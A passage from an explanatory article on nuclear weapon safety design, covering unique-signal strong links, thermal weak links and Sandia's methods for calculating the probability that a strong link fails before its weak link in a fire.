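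The first intent link, the MC2969, is the other exception. Some weapon systems needed a way to return the link to safe after arming, so its designers made it resettable and gave it a longer pattern of 47 events. A resettable link can only delay an accidental match, because a fault could operate it repeatedly. The designers assumed that a fault might go uncorrected for 30 days, operating the switch as fast as the mechanism allowed, and chose a pattern long enough to make an accidental match unlikely even then.

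### Why accidents are not coin tosses

Two choices at each of 24 steps give 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible patterns. If an accident produced each step like a fair coin toss, its chance of matching the right pattern in one try would be about 6 in 100 million.

A damaged electrical system may favour one result because of how wires run through a cable, how a circuit board is laid out or how a computer program is designed. Mueller and colleagues show the effect with a pattern of 23 A's followed by one B. Fair coin tosses would produce this pattern, like any other of the same length, about 6 times in 100 million. If a fault produces A's 23 times out of 24, the chance rises to about 1.6 per cent, more than 250,000 times higher.

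A pattern with equal numbers of A's and B's does not have this problem. For the shortest such pattern, an A followed by a B, the chance of a match is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of an A. This is highest, at one quarter, when P is one half. The chance of matching a pattern of 12 A's and 12 B's is also highest when P is one half, as long as each event is independent of the others. A fault that favours either kind by 60 to 40 lowers that chance from about 6 in 100 million to less than 4 in 100 million.

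Engineers also balance the pairs of neighbouring events, because equal numbers of A and B are not enough if one event affects the next. For example, a loose wire might swing between two contacts and produce A and B alternately. If it touched the A contact first, it would match an alternating pattern, even though that pattern has 12 of each event. A modern pattern has 23 neighbouring pairs, for example 6 of AA, 6 of AB, 5 of BA and 6 of BB.

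To test a pattern, they calculate its chance under the most dangerous fault of this type, which is one that produces each pair in the same proportions as the pattern does. After an A, such a fault produces another A half the time. After a B, it produces an A five times in eleven and another B six times in eleven. For the example above, the chance of a match is

(6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ × (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ ≈ 1.2 in 10 million.

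This is about twice the coin-toss figure, almost entirely because the formula uses a shortcut and takes the first event as given. Twenty-three fair coin tosses would match the other events almost as often. So once the pairs are balanced, a dependence between neighbouring events makes a fault practically no more likely to match the sequence.

A pattern's balance can matter more than its length. The MC2969's 47-event pattern has long runs of A's, and Cooper calculated that a balanced 28-event pattern would do as well on this test.

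The same reasoning explains why designers use only two kinds of event. Cooper compares the pattern ABCD, which uses four kinds, with ABBBABAA, which uses two. A random source would produce either pattern one time in 256. But if a fault makes B follow A, C follow B and D follow C, only the first event of ABCD is random, so the fault produces the pattern one time in four. The worst fault of the same type would produce ABBBABAA only one time in 216.

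### How far the calculation can be trusted

These calculations cover faults in which each event depends at most on the one before it. In real faults, an event may depend on others further back, and no pattern is safe against all such faults. Cooper demonstrates this by adding three sine waves and sampling the sum at 24 evenly spaced moments. Writing A for each negative value and B for each of the others exactly reproduces the pattern of a modern trajectory link. A few ordinary oscillations could therefore generate the whole signal, although Cooper chose the waves to get this result, so it does not show that an accident would do the same.

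Cooper allows for more complicated dependence with a rule of thumb that raises the calculated chance to the power of two-thirds, which turns 1.2 in 10 million into about 1 in 40,000. He presents the two numbers as a rough range and warns against treating them as accurate in absolute terms. Plummer and Greenwood are therefore more confident than Cooper's analysis supports when they state that the odds of accidental generation are far below one in a million. The design does not need odds that low from the signal alone, because even the higher estimate is one-fortieth of the one-in-a-thousand chance that Sandia allowed for each link and its protections. Mueller and colleagues write that they chose 24 events partly by engineering judgement, and that this length leaves room for protection to fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

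Cooper also explains why the coin-toss figure is not safe to rely on even as an average. If two coins are bent in unknown ways, the average chance of two heads is exactly one quarter when every degree of bias is equally likely and the two biases are independent. But neither assumption has been established. The same cause could have bent both coins, and they might both land heads every time. Treating a lack of knowledge as a known spread of probabilities makes the answer look more certain than it is, and the effect grows over 24 coins.

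### Choosing a pattern

Since the calculation cannot cover every kind of fault, engineers add rules based on how faults tend to behave. The same event may not occur more than four times in a row, because natural processes often continue once they have begun. A's and B's should differ in how often they appear singly, in pairs and in longer runs, so that a fault would have to produce the two kinds of event differently. No long stretch of the pattern should recur, whether forwards, backwards or with the A's and B's swapped.

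The two patterns in a weapon must also differ from each other. By chance, they would match at about half of their 24 positions, and the rule allows between 9 and 15 matches. If they matched at too many, a fault that produced one signal would nearly produce the other. Too few matches would be just as bad, because reversing two wires turns every A into a B and every B into an A, which would nearly turn one pattern into the other.

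Of nearly 17 million possible patterns, only several dozen pass the initial tests, and fewer than two dozen are suitable for use in weapons. People make the final choice, and according to Cooper, experienced staff may reject a pattern just because something about it bothers them.

He gives an example of an unsuitable pattern that the numerical tests failed to catch. It had equal numbers of A's and B's, balanced pairs and an acceptable number of runs, and it did about as well on other measures of randomness as patterns already in use. But it differed in only one place from the output of a very common circuit for generating pseudorandom numbers. Damage might leave such a circuit connected to the strong link, or a designer might install one nearby for an unrelated purpose. The tests missed this problem because they measured how irregular the pattern looked rather than how hard it was to produce.

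### One event at a time

All of this assumes that a fault would have to produce 24 separate events. Cooper uses a roulette wheel to explain why this matters. Suppose the wheel has a sector for each of the 16,777,216 patterns. If it has a bias towards the correct one, a single spin could open the link, and no choice of pattern could rule that out. Now suppose the wheel has only two sectors, A and B, and someone spins it 24 times. A bias towards either sector makes a balanced pattern less likely. Breaking the signal into separate events therefore lets the designer limit the effect of a bias without knowing what the bias is.

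Computers made this rule harder to keep. A single digital message can hold all 24 events, and in the 1980s communications engineers were tempted to send them that way. One misdirected message, or one wrong read from memory, could have supplied the whole signal. In September 1989 three Sandia directors wrote to military officials that each event must have its own message. This was a small burden, since a modern digital link can send 24 short messages almost instantly.

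The aircraft keyboards used to enter the signal caused the same problem. In one design, the operator entered the MC2969's 47 events with eight keystrokes, each of which told a computer how many identical events to send. Its designers assumed 16 equally likely keys and calculated a chance of about 2 in 10 billion that random keystrokes would match the signal. Cooper counted only the seven keys that the signal used, assumed that some keys were likely to follow others, and got nearly 4 in 1,000. One of his colleagues also challenged the practice of counting unused keys, asking the original analysts whether adding more of them would make the keyboard safer. Cooper admits that his own assumptions are no more certain than the designers'. But two plausible models of the same keyboard gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million, so neither could support a safety claim.

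Cooper's *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals* attributes such errors to methods that suit normal conditions but mislead engineers who apply them to accidents. A badly used signal can then give engineers false confidence.

### Where strong links fail

The signal protects against only one of the ways in which energy can get through. Cooper's model has three: an accident may generate the right pattern, current may get around the link, or mechanical damage may force it. If these are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

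1 − (1 − P_signal) × (1 − P_electrical) × (1 − P_mechanical).

Suppose that electrical and mechanical bypass each have a chance of 1 in 10,000. The total is then about 2 in 10,000. Adding a 1.2 in 10 million chance of an accidental signal hardly changes that total, so a longer pattern would barely help. Designers can make an accidental signal as unlikely as they like by adding events to the pattern, but they can't strengthen metal and insulation as easily, so the link's hardware sets the practical limit on its safety.

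The electrical paths include the exposed detonator cables that led Livermore to design its own strong link. Another is high-voltage breakdown, in which a voltage high enough to jump an air gap crosses a pair of open contacts. This can happen even when the discriminator is locked and working perfectly, because the current doesn't have to move it. Magnetic links reduce this danger, but they do not protect cables that bypass them.

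A poorly chosen driver can weaken the discriminator. Some small piezoelectric motors, which use materials that change shape under voltage, keep moving for as long as current flows. A long pulse could then carry the mechanism through several identical events, and 12 pulses of the right lengths could have the same effect as 24. Cooper calculates that this would make an accidental match nearly 200 times more likely under the test for neighbouring events. Plummer and Greenwood described piezoelectric motors in 1998 as a promising way to make strong links smaller. In 2002 Cooper wrote that every piezoelectric driver proposed by then had this fault.

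Any strong link will fail if it gets hot enough, so it only has to outlast the weak link. In the first generation, the weak link was a capacitor, and designers did not always place it close to the strong links. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a hot spot could ruin a strong link while the capacitor, in a cooler part of the weapon, could still hold a charge.

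## Weak links: parts designed to fail first

Every barrier melts or ruptures at some level of heat or force, so a weapon needs a weak link that fails before the barrier does and makes the weapon a dud. Thicker steel only raises that level, and nobody can predict how severe the worst accident will be. The weak link leaves the weapon operable in ordinary handling but disables it in a severe accident, which restores part of the protection that removable capsules once gave.

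*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018), a set of Sandia briefing slides, describes a four-step procedure in which the weak link comes last. Designers first provide incompatibility, isolation and strong links. They then ask which of these protections could fail, and add a weak link that disables the weapon before that happens.

### What a weak link has to do

Donnell defines a weak link as a part essential to detonation that "fails predictably and irreversibly in specific abnormal environments" because of basic physics and chemistry. Since it also has to fail before the strong links do, a weak link must meet six requirements:

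- Detonation is impossible without it. Losing a part that has a substitute would not disable the weapon.
- It fails at a lower stress than the strong links and the barrier, but survives ordinary service. Normal conditions can reach 155 degrees Fahrenheit, so a thermal weak link has to fail somewhere between that and the temperature that ruins a strong link.
- Its failure is permanent. Fires go out and wreckage cools, and a part that recovered could leave a working weapon behind a ruined strong link.
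- It fails because of a property of its material, such as a melting point, which does not depend on what the accident does to the wiring.
- It needs no power, sensor or decision, since the accident might destroy whatever supplies them.
- It sits where it feels the same stress as the strong link.

Whether a part is essential depends on where the energy comes from. Brewer describes three routes, which he calls doors. Front-door energy is stored or produced inside the weapon, by the intended source or by another device that could fire the detonators. Side-door energy reaches the detonation system from anywhere else. In a back-door accident, something sets off the explosive directly. A melted capacitor removes the intended front-door source, but the barrier still has to block side-door energy, and one-point safety still has to prevent a nuclear yield in a back-door accident.

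Only weak links must disable the weapon permanently. Brewer also allows parts that disable it reversibly, but, much like strong links, these must not respond to any form of unintended energy. A reversible part is in effect another lock, and it could fail in the same ways as the locks that the weak link backs up.

Some material properties are more dependable than others. Donnell's examples are melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength. But strength can vary a good deal within one grade of metal. In *Approaches for Validating Container Breach/Failure in Abnormal Thermal Environments*, Antoun (2016) pulled apart samples of a common stainless steel at temperatures from room temperature to 800 degrees Celsius. Steel from a tube behaved substantially differently from steel from a solid bar at every temperature, and it broke after much less stretching. Melting point depends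 far less on how the mill formed the metal. A weak link designed to tear at a certain load would need tests on the same metal stock used in the weapon.

A strong link and its weak link should be in the same place, so that anything that heats the strong link also heats the weak link. Elsewhere in the weapon, Brewer recommends measures such as putting separate safety subsystems in different places and making them from different materials, so that they don't fail for the same reason. A strong link and its weak link also need different materials, because the strong link must outlast the weak link.

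### A fire on one side

Donnell illustrates the principle with a capacitor that fails at 300 degrees Fahrenheit and a strong link that fails at 1,100 (about 150 and 590 degrees Celsius). If both parts warmed evenly, the capacitor would fail while the strong link was still isolating the weapon.

But fires seldom heat everything evenly, and Donnell's worst case is a fire that heats one side. If the strong link faces the flames and the capacitor is further away, the strong link is always hotter. The table applies his two thresholds to invented temperatures. The first three rows show one fire over time, and the last shows a fire focused more tightly on the strong link.

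| Strong link | Capacitor | State of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 700°F | 200°F | Both parts work, and the strong link keeps energy out |
| 1,000°F | 320°F | The capacitor has failed, and the strong link still holds |
| 1,200°F | 450°F | Both have failed, but the weapon is already a dud |
| 1,100°F | 250°F | The strong link has failed first, and assured safety is lost |

Assured safety is lost only if the capacitor is more than 800 degrees cooler than the strong link when the strong link fails. Flames on the capacitor's side would make the capacitor fail sooner.

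This is why Donnell warns that a very severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous. A large fire that engulfs the weapon heats both links, whereas a smaller flame aimed at the strong link can create a greater temperature difference between them. Antoun writes that Sandia National Laboratories considers both kinds of fire, with and without mechanical damage. Sandia has also developed models of fires in carbon-composite airframes, which usually burn less intensely than fuel fires but for much longer. It expects these fires could make safety margins harder to understand.

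The outcome depends on the two thresholds and on how quickly each part heats up. An expert committee's report, quoted in Citizendium's *Weak link-strong link*, therefore states that the switch should stay open for much longer than the weak link takes to disable the power source.

### Capacitors in the wrong place

First-generation designs met the temperature requirement but not always the placement requirement. Plummer and Greenwood write that designers "identified" the capacitor as the thermal weak link, which suggests the designers gave a new role to a part the firing system already needed. That would have saved space, but the capacitor's position would then have depended on other needs. In Donnell's example, a capacitor touching the strong link could hardly be 800 degrees cooler than the link, but one in a distant part of the weapon might be, if the fire made a hot spot at the strong link.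 A lower melting point would have reduced this danger without removing it, and the melting point could not have gone below the limit set by ordinary service.

Placement later became a separate design principle. The abstract of *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a tutorial based on Sandia's burned boards, lists "collocation" with strong links, weak links and the barrier as the elements of today's approach.

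Livermore's detonator link went furthest in this direction. Its explosive pellet is both part of the strong link and the thermal weak link, so a fire cannot easily heat the mechanism without also heating the pellet. The heat presumably burns or decomposes the pellet, leaving the detonator with nothing to pass its explosion on to.

The pellet also protects against stray energy that fires the detonator through Brewer's side door, which a failed capacitor does not block. Neither the pellet nor the capacitor prevents fire or impact from setting off the main explosive directly.

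### When the barrier fails first

A weak link also has to fail before the barrier does, and a barrier can fail well below its melting point. Some weapon parts sit in foam inside sealed steel housings. Antoun explains that the foam decomposes in a fire and gives off gas, which can build up enough pressure to split a wall or a weld. The split opens a path for stray electricity even if the strong link still works. If the housing splits before the weak link fails, Sandia counts it as a loss of assured safety.

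Sandia measured the effect in foam-filled stainless-steel cans, 3.5 inches across, with welded lids. In five tests, engineers heated upright cans with lamps at 150 degrees Celsius per minute until the lids reached 800 degrees. The cans failed after an average of 15.6 minutes, at about 1,017 pounds per square inch (nearly 70 times atmospheric pressure), when the welds were at 650 to 750 degrees. Some cans vented gas, and in others the weld gave way abruptly.

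The cans were test pieces, so these figures are not estimates for a weapon. The five results were close to each other but hard to explain from the properties of the weld. When engineers cut up similar cans and pulled on small pieces of weld, the pieces stretched before breaking, which did not explain the brittle failures in whole cans. Analysts never matched the measurements in their models. It is therefore easier to predict when a capacitor will melt than when the housing around it will split.

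### Crush, impact and electricity

Much less is public about weak links in crashes. According to the Department of Defense, any force strong enough to get past a strong link will rupture the weak link and "freeze" the electrical system in a safe condition. According to the committee report quoted by Citizendium, a designer can make a capacitor fail predictably under high temperature, energetic impact or both, as in an aircraft crash. Neither source gives the load at which either part would fail.

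The department's claim is best read as a design goal until someone publishes the tests behind it. Heat spreads through metal from one part to the next, but a fragment can pierce one part and miss its neighbour. Donnell defines a weak link by its failure in specific environments, so a part that is a weak link in a fire may not be one in a crash. His slides show crush and puncture among the threats to the barrier, but his worked example is about heat.

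The weak link backs up the strong links only against stresses that also damage it, so it may do nothing in a purely electrical accident. Wolfgang imagines a downed power line touching a weapon after a transport accident. The weak link stays intact, and the two strong links alone have to keep the current out. If fuel then catches fire, the strong links will eventually weaken by an unknown amount, and safety will depend on the weak link having melted.

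### Why a fuse or an automatic shutdown is not enough

An ordinary fuse would make a poor weak link, even though it needs no power or sensor and does not repair itself. It melts in response to the current flowing through it, so a fire could ruin a strong link without blowing the fuse. A fuse that responds to outside heat would avoid this problem, but it would still protect only by leaving a gap in the circuit, which charred plastic or a loose wire could bridge. An accident is much less likely to replace a melted capacitor, because something else would have to store the charge and release it as the right pulse.

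An automatic shutdown would have a sensor to detect the fire, a circuit to determine whether the weapon was in danger, and a device to disable it. Brewer calls this protection active, because something has to happen before the system is safe. His example is an air bag, which a crash must trigger. A physical barrier is passive, because it is already in place. He considers inherent safety best and passive safety good, and accepts active safety if solid physics supports it in the relevant conditions.

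That is difficult to show for a shutdown in a burning weapon. The sensor, wiring, circuit and power supply would all have to survive until the shutdown was complete, and the fire that threatens the strong link could also damage them. Analysts would again have to predict how damaged electronics behave, which Sandia had tried to avoid.

Brewer calls a weak link passive, although it doesn't quite fit his definition, because a capacitor starts out working and has to change before it makes the weapon safe. But the fire that creates the danger also supplies the heat for that change, and no other equipment has to respond. Wolfgang compares this to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must melt long before the steel head does. A weak link needs nothing more once it has melted, though, while the sprinkler still needs water in the pipe.

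Stevens considered a much more drastic active method in his first years as head of nuclear safety at Sandia. A built-in mechanism would deliberately set off the weapon's chemical explosive in a severe accident, or if someone tried to bypass its controls. The explosion would have scattered plutonium, so he asked a small group how much of that risk the public might accept. The group concluded that the safety goal would have to be so strict that weapon designers could not tolerate the constraints. A self-destruct mechanism that operated by mistake could contaminate the surrounding area, whereas a capacitor that fails unnecessarily only disables one weapon.

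### Why a failed weak link is good news

The word "failure" has opposite meanings for the two kinds of link. In *Effect of delayed link failure on probability of loss of assured safety*, Oberkampf describes the system as unsafe when the weak links have not deactivated it and the strong links have failed in a way that could let it operate. By this definition, a strong link that jams shut has not failed, even though it no longer works as a switch. A capacitor serving as a weak link is reliable in the ordinary sense if it survives a fire undamaged, but if the strong links have failed, the weapon is no longer assuredly safe because the capacitor still works.

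A weapon in this state may never detonate, because firing energy still has to reach the detonators in a form that can set them off. Sandia's standard does not count the chance that this won't happen toward the weapon's safety.

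## Calculating which link fails first

The probability of loss of assured safety (PLOAS) is the term Sandia's analysts use for the chance that an accident ruins a weapon's strong links while its weak links still work. In *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004) explain how to calculate it for a weapon in a fire. They stress that PLOAS is not the probability that the weapon will operate. If PLOAS is 1 in 100 for a certain fire, the strong links would fail before the weak links in about one of every hundred weapons exposed to that fire.

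PLOAS also leaves out how often accidents happen. In a later report on delayed link failure, Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2007) define it for one specific accident, such as a fire with well-defined properties, so the same weapon can have a different PLOAS in different fires. PLOAS covers only link failure, so analysts have to estimate separately the chances that an accident reproduces the unique signal or sets off the explosive directly.

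As a weapon heats up, each link fails at a time that depends on how fast it warms and how much heat it can take. Helton and colleagues describe this as "a race through time" between the links. Reliability engineers call similar problems "competing risks." Mike Bohn wrote an earlier program for this problem, named P-RACE.

### One weak link and one strong link

The 2004 report works through a simple case with invented numbers. Both links start at 100 degrees Celsius. The weak link warms by 2 degrees a minute and the strong link by 2.1. Because manufactured parts vary, neither has an exact failure temperature. The weak link is equally likely to fail at any temperature between 200 and 600 degrees, and the strong link at any temperature between 500 and 1,000.

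The strong link cannot fail until it reaches 500 degrees, which takes 400 ÷ 2.1, or about 190.5 minutes. The weak link will have failed by the time it reaches 600 degrees, after 250 minutes. So the strong link can fail first only if both links fail between those two times.

- During this period the strong link warms from 500 to 625 degrees. That is 125 degrees of its 500-degree range, so the chance that it fails in this period is 0.25.
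- The weak link warms from about 481 to 600 degrees. That is 119 degrees of its 400-degree range, a chance of about 0.298.
- If both fail in this period, either is equally likely to fail first, because each warms steadily and could fail at any moment in it with equal probability.

PLOAS is therefore 0.25 × 0.298 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0372, or nearly 4 per cent.

Helton and colleagues reach the same figure with an integral, which also works when the links warm unevenly or their failure temperatures follow another distribution. In terms of failure times, it is

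PLOAS = ∫ f_S(t) × [1 − F_W(t)] dt,

where f_S(t) is the probability density of the strong link's failure time and F_W(t) is the chance that the weak link has failed by time t. The integral takes each moment at which the strong link might fail, multiplies by the chance that the weak link is still working then, and adds up the results.

An analyst will underestimate PLOAS by taking the chance that the strong link has failed by the end of the fire and multiplying it by the chance that the weak link has not. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013) prove this in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure Modes* and call the mistake an easy one to make. The calculation leaves out cases in which the weak link failed, but only after the strong link. In the example, the fire lasts 500 minutes, by which time the weak link has certainly failed, so the calculation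 gives zero.

In this example, the weak link always fails by 250 minutes if the fire keeps burning, so a weapon that lost its assured safety would regain some of it within an hour. PLOAS still counts such a case as a loss. It treats a one-minute gap between the two failures the same as a fire that dies down and leaves the weapon with a ruined strong link and a working weak link.

### What placement is worth

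If the two links were side by side and both warmed by 2 degrees a minute, the strong link could fail first only if both failed between 500 and 600 degrees. The strong link has a 100 in 500 chance of failing in that range and the weak link has a 100 in 400 chance, so PLOAS is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025. Warming the strong link 5 per cent faster than the weak link therefore raises PLOAS by almost half. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other heating rates, with the weak link always warming by 2 degrees a minute.

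| Strong link warms by (°C per minute) | PLOAS |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.025 |
| 2.1 | 0.037 |
| 2.5 | 0.10 |
| 3.0 | 0.20 |

A hot spot at the strong link moves a design down the table. Putting the links close together keeps it near the second row but can't bring PLOAS to zero, because some weak links survive to a higher temperature than some strong links can. With equal heating, reaching zero would require a weak link that always fails below 500 degrees. The ranges presumably overlap so that the example has an answer worth calculating. In Donnell's example of a capacitor and a strong link, the failure temperatures were 800 degrees Fahrenheit apart.

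### Several links

With two or more links of each kind, an analyst first has to decide which combination of failures counts as a loss. If two strong links block the same path in series, both must fail before energy can get through, but if each blocks a separate path, the failure of either one is enough. The failure of any one weak link may disable the weapon, or all of them may have to fail.

Helton and colleagues give an integral for each of the four combinations. All four have the form

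PLOAS(t) = Σₖ ∫₀ᵗ Aₖ(τ) × B(τ) dF_S,k(τ).

The sum runs over the strong links. For each one, dF_S,k(τ) is the chance that it fails at moment τ, Aₖ is the chance that the other strong links are then in the condition that makes this failure decisive, and B is the chance that the weak links have not yet disabled the weapon. F_S and F_W are the chances that a given strong or weak link, respectively, has failed by time τ, and Π denotes the product of the chances for the separate links.

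| Assured safety is lost if | Aₖ | B | PLOAS for two identical links of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strong links fail before any weak link | All the others have failed: Π F_S | No weak link has failed: Π (1 − F_W) | 1/6 |
| Any strong link fails before any weak link | None of the others has failed: Π (1 − F_S) | No weak link has failed: Π (1 − F_W) | 1/2 |
| All strong links fail before all weak links | All the others have failed: Π F_S | At least one weak link still works: 1 − Π F_W | 1/2 |
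| Any strong link fails before all weak links | None of the others has failed: Π (1 − F_S) | At least one weak link still works: 1 − Π F_W | 5/6 |

The last column assumes that all four links have the same distribution of failure times. A weapon built this way would be unsafe, but the assumption makes the calculation easy. Writing S for a strong link and W for a weak one, the links can fail in six equally likely orders: SSWW, SWSW, SWWS, WSSW, WSWS and WWSS. Both strong links fail before either weak link only in SSWW, so the first definition gives 1/6. A strong link fails first in three of the orders, and a weak link fails last in three, so each of those definitions gives 1/2. The fourth definition counts every order except WWSS, which gives 5/6. The choice of definition can therefore change the answer by a factor of five.

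These fractions do not depend on how the links heat up, so they are useful for checking software. Oberkampf, in *Verification test problems for the calculation of probability of loss of assured safety*, proposed problems for the four definitions, and Helton and colleagues ran identical links through their own program. With 10,000 time steps, the program gave 0.1662, compared with the exact answer of 1/6, or 0.1667. They call such agreement strong indication, though not absolute proof, that the program is correct. The test can catch errors in the mathematics or the code, but not a wrong assumption about the fire.

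### When links are not independent

Two strong links that share a weak link protect less than their separate figures suggest. If all three parts are identical, the formula gives a 1/3 chance that both strong links fail before the weak link, because each part is equally likely to fail last. Multiplying the strong links' separate chances of 1/2 would give only 1/4. That figure is too low because a weak link that happens to be unusually tough is likely to outlast both strong links.

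The effect is larger in the 2004 example. Adding a second strong link, with the same heating rate and failure range as the first, reduces PLOAS from 0.0372 to 0.0062. Squaring 0.0372 would give 0.0014, less than a quarter of the correct value. This is one reason for Plummer and Greenwood's advice that each strong link should ideally have its own weak link.

The figure of 0.0062 assumes that the two strong links vary independently. Helton and colleagues note that all their formulas require the random variation in one link to be uncorrelated with the variation in another. The formulas cannot be used to check whether this is true of the parts in a real weapon. If both strong links came from one batch and always failed at the same temperature, the second would add no protection and PLOAS would return to 0.0372, six times as high.

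Their most elaborate example is an imaginary object with 16 compartments in a fire at 800 kelvin (about 530 degrees Celsius). Equations describe the heat passing between compartments. Some of the object's strong links fail from heat. Others fail from pressure, and they withstand less of it as they get hotter, much like the foam-filled cans in Antoun's tests. The authors chose the numbers to produce interesting results and state that the analysis does not represent any specific system of interest to Sandia.

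In one version, the object has a single weak link, and two heat-sensitive strong links must both fail before it does for assured safety to be lost. PLOAS after 200 minutes is 1.6 per cent. If a second weak link in another compartment can also disable the object, PLOAS falls to about 1.3 in 100,000, about 1,200 times lower. The number of weak links alone doesn't explain such a large improvement. In the simpler 2004 example, a second weak link identical to the first would lower PLOAS from 0.037 to 0.0074, a factor of five. The second weak link in the 16-compartment object differs from the first in position and failure temperature, so it can fail early enough in cases where the first does not.

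### Delayed failure

The calculations so far assume that a link fails the instant it reaches its failure temperature. Real parts may take longer. A part that melts, for example, has to absorb more heat after it reaches its melting point. In their 2007 report, Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf therefore add a delay, either fixed or dependent on temperature, between reaching the failure temperature and failing.

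A delay in failing changes PLOAS only if it differs between the links. In the 2004 example, a ten-minute delay in the weak link alone would raise PLOAS from 0.037 to 0.051, and the same delay in the strong link alone would lower it to 0.026. A designer who tests a weak link therefore needs to measure both the temperature at which it begins to fail and how long it then takes to fail.

Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry (2022), in a later paper also called *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure Modes*, generalize the idea by adding a delay between a precursor condition in a link and the link's failure. The delay can be constant, vary at random from part to part, or depend on the state of the link when the precursor occurs. A random delay is useful because two capacitors of the same design may take different times to melt even if they begin at the same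 temperature.

### Margins

PLOAS depends only on which link fails first, not on how much time separates the failures. Two designcould both have a PLOAS near zero even if the weak link usually fails two minutes before the strong link in one and two hours before it in the other. In the first design, the strong link could fail first if the fire heated the weapon slightly differently than the analysts assumed.

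Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry (2018), in *Margins Associated with Loss of Assured Safety*, measure this closeness in three ways. They did the work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American stockpile, which requires its laboratories to quantify margins and uncertainties. In a fire, the three margins are:

- The time margin is the time at which the strong link fails minus the time at which the weak link fails.
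- The failure-temperature margin is the temperature at which the strong link fails minus the temperature at which the weak link fails.
- The strong-link margin is the strong link's temperature when it fails minus its own temperature at the moment the weak link fails. If the weak link fails first, this is how much hotter the strong link could still have become.

The table shows these, rounded, for two pairs of parts from the 2004 example. In the first pair, both parts have failure temperatures in the middle of their ranges. The second pair combines a weak link that fails at a relatively high temperature with a strong link that fails at a relatively low one.

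| Weak link fails at | Strong link fails at | Time margin | Failure-temperature margin | Strong-link margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400°C, after 150 minutes | 750°C, after 310 minutes | +160 minutes | +350°C | +335°C |
| 590°C, after 245 minutes | 605°C, after 240 minutes | −5 minutes | +15°C | −10°C |

In the second row, the strong link withstands a higher temperature than the weak link but fails first because it heats up faster. A designer who compared only the two failure temperatures would think this pair was safe. The time margin and the strong-link margin are both negative, which correctly indicates the loss. PLOAS is the probability that the time margin is negative, so the full distribution of that margin gives PLOAS and also shows how small the margin is in the safe outcomes.

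### Variation between parts and ignorance about the fire

The 0.0372 in the 2004 example comes entirely from differences between manufactured parts, because the example treats the heating rates as known exactly. In a real accident nobody knows them. If the strong link could warm by anywhere from 1.6 to 3 degrees a minute, PLOAS could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent, according to the table of heating rates.

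Analysts call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. Helton and colleagues define aleatory uncertainty as random variability in the properties of a system. Epistemic uncertainty is poor knowledge of a quantity that has one fixed value. Better measurements of the fire can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but measuring parts more carefully does not reduce the variation among them.

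Suppose an analyst thinks the strong link is equally likely to warm by 2 or by 3 degrees a minute. The average PLOAS is about 0.11. The unknown heating rate affects every weapon at once, so out of 100 weapons in the same fire, either 2–3 or about 20 would lose assured safety, depending on which rate is right. The average conceals this, because about 11 of the 100 would lose assured safety if the figure described only variation between parts.

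To keep the two kinds apart, Helton and colleagues calculate PLOAS many times with different inputs. In the fire with 16 compartments, they treat 40 inputs as unknown. Twenty-six are physical quantities, such as the fire's temperature and the rates at which heat passes between compartments, and each may be up to 10 per cent above or below its base value. The other 14 describe the random variation itself, because the analysts may also be wrong about how much the links vary. They draw 100 combinations of these inputs, using a method that spreads the choices evenly over each input's range, and calculate a separate PLOAS for each.

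The result is 100 curves of PLOAS against time, each of which accounts for random variation under one set of assumptions. The spread between the curves shows how much the answer depends on what the analysts do not know, but only for the unknowns they thought to list. If the model leaves out a path for heat, as the old fault trees left out paths for current, all 100 curves will leave it out too.

### When there is too little evidence for a probability

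The 100 combinations still require a probability distribution for every unknown quantity. Helton, Brooks and Darby (2019) argue in *Evidence Theory Representations for Loss of Assured Safety* that such a distribution can imply more knowledge than anyone has. If engineers know only that a link fails somewhere between 200 and 600 degrees, treating every temperature as equally likely means claiming, without evidence, that the link has a 1 in 400 chance of failing between 317 and 318.

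Evidence theory lets analysts give weight to a range of values without saying how the weight is spread within it. The 2019 report illustrates this with five estimates of a link's failure temperature, which might come from separate analyses or different experts.

| Estimated range (°C) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 450–750 | 0.1 |
| 550–700 | 0.2 |
| 600–725 | 0.4 |
| 650–850 | 0.2 |
| 800–950 | 0.1 |

To judge how likely the link is to fail between 500 and 750 degrees, an analyst calculates two numbers. Belief is the total weight of the ranges that lie entirely within those limits. Only the second and third do, which gives 0.6. Plausibility is the total weight of the ranges that lie at least partly within those limits. Every range but the last does, which gives 0.9. Spreading each weight evenly over its range would give an ordinary probability of 0.78, which lies between belief and plausibility,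 as any probability consistent with the five estimates must. The method still requires judgement because someone has to choose the weights, and the authors warn that ranking experts is difficult and potentially risky.

The figure of 0.0372 in the 2004 example depends on the assumption that every temperature in each failure range is equally likely. If engineers knew only the two ranges, the same approach would give a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 for a loss, because the strong link might always fail first or never fail first.

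More evidence would narrow the gap. Suppose tests justified a weight of 0.9 for the claim that the weak link fails below 450 degrees. The strong link cannot fail until the weak link has reached 481 degrees, so a loss would be impossible in those cases and its plausibility would drop to 0.1. Plausibility is the more useful of the two numbers for a safety claim because it is the highest chance of loss that the evidence allows. *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/Strong Link Systems* (Brooks, Darby and Helton, 2021) extends the method to margins of time and temperature, so that a margin can also have an upper and a lower bound.

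### Very small probabilities

The example's PLOAS of nearly 4 per cent is far higher than any designer would accept, and smaller values are harder to calculate reliably. One common method, Monte Carlo, draws failure temperatures at random, works out which link fails first, and repeats this many times. Helton and colleagues note that when PLOAS is near one in a million, only about one draw in a million produces a loss.

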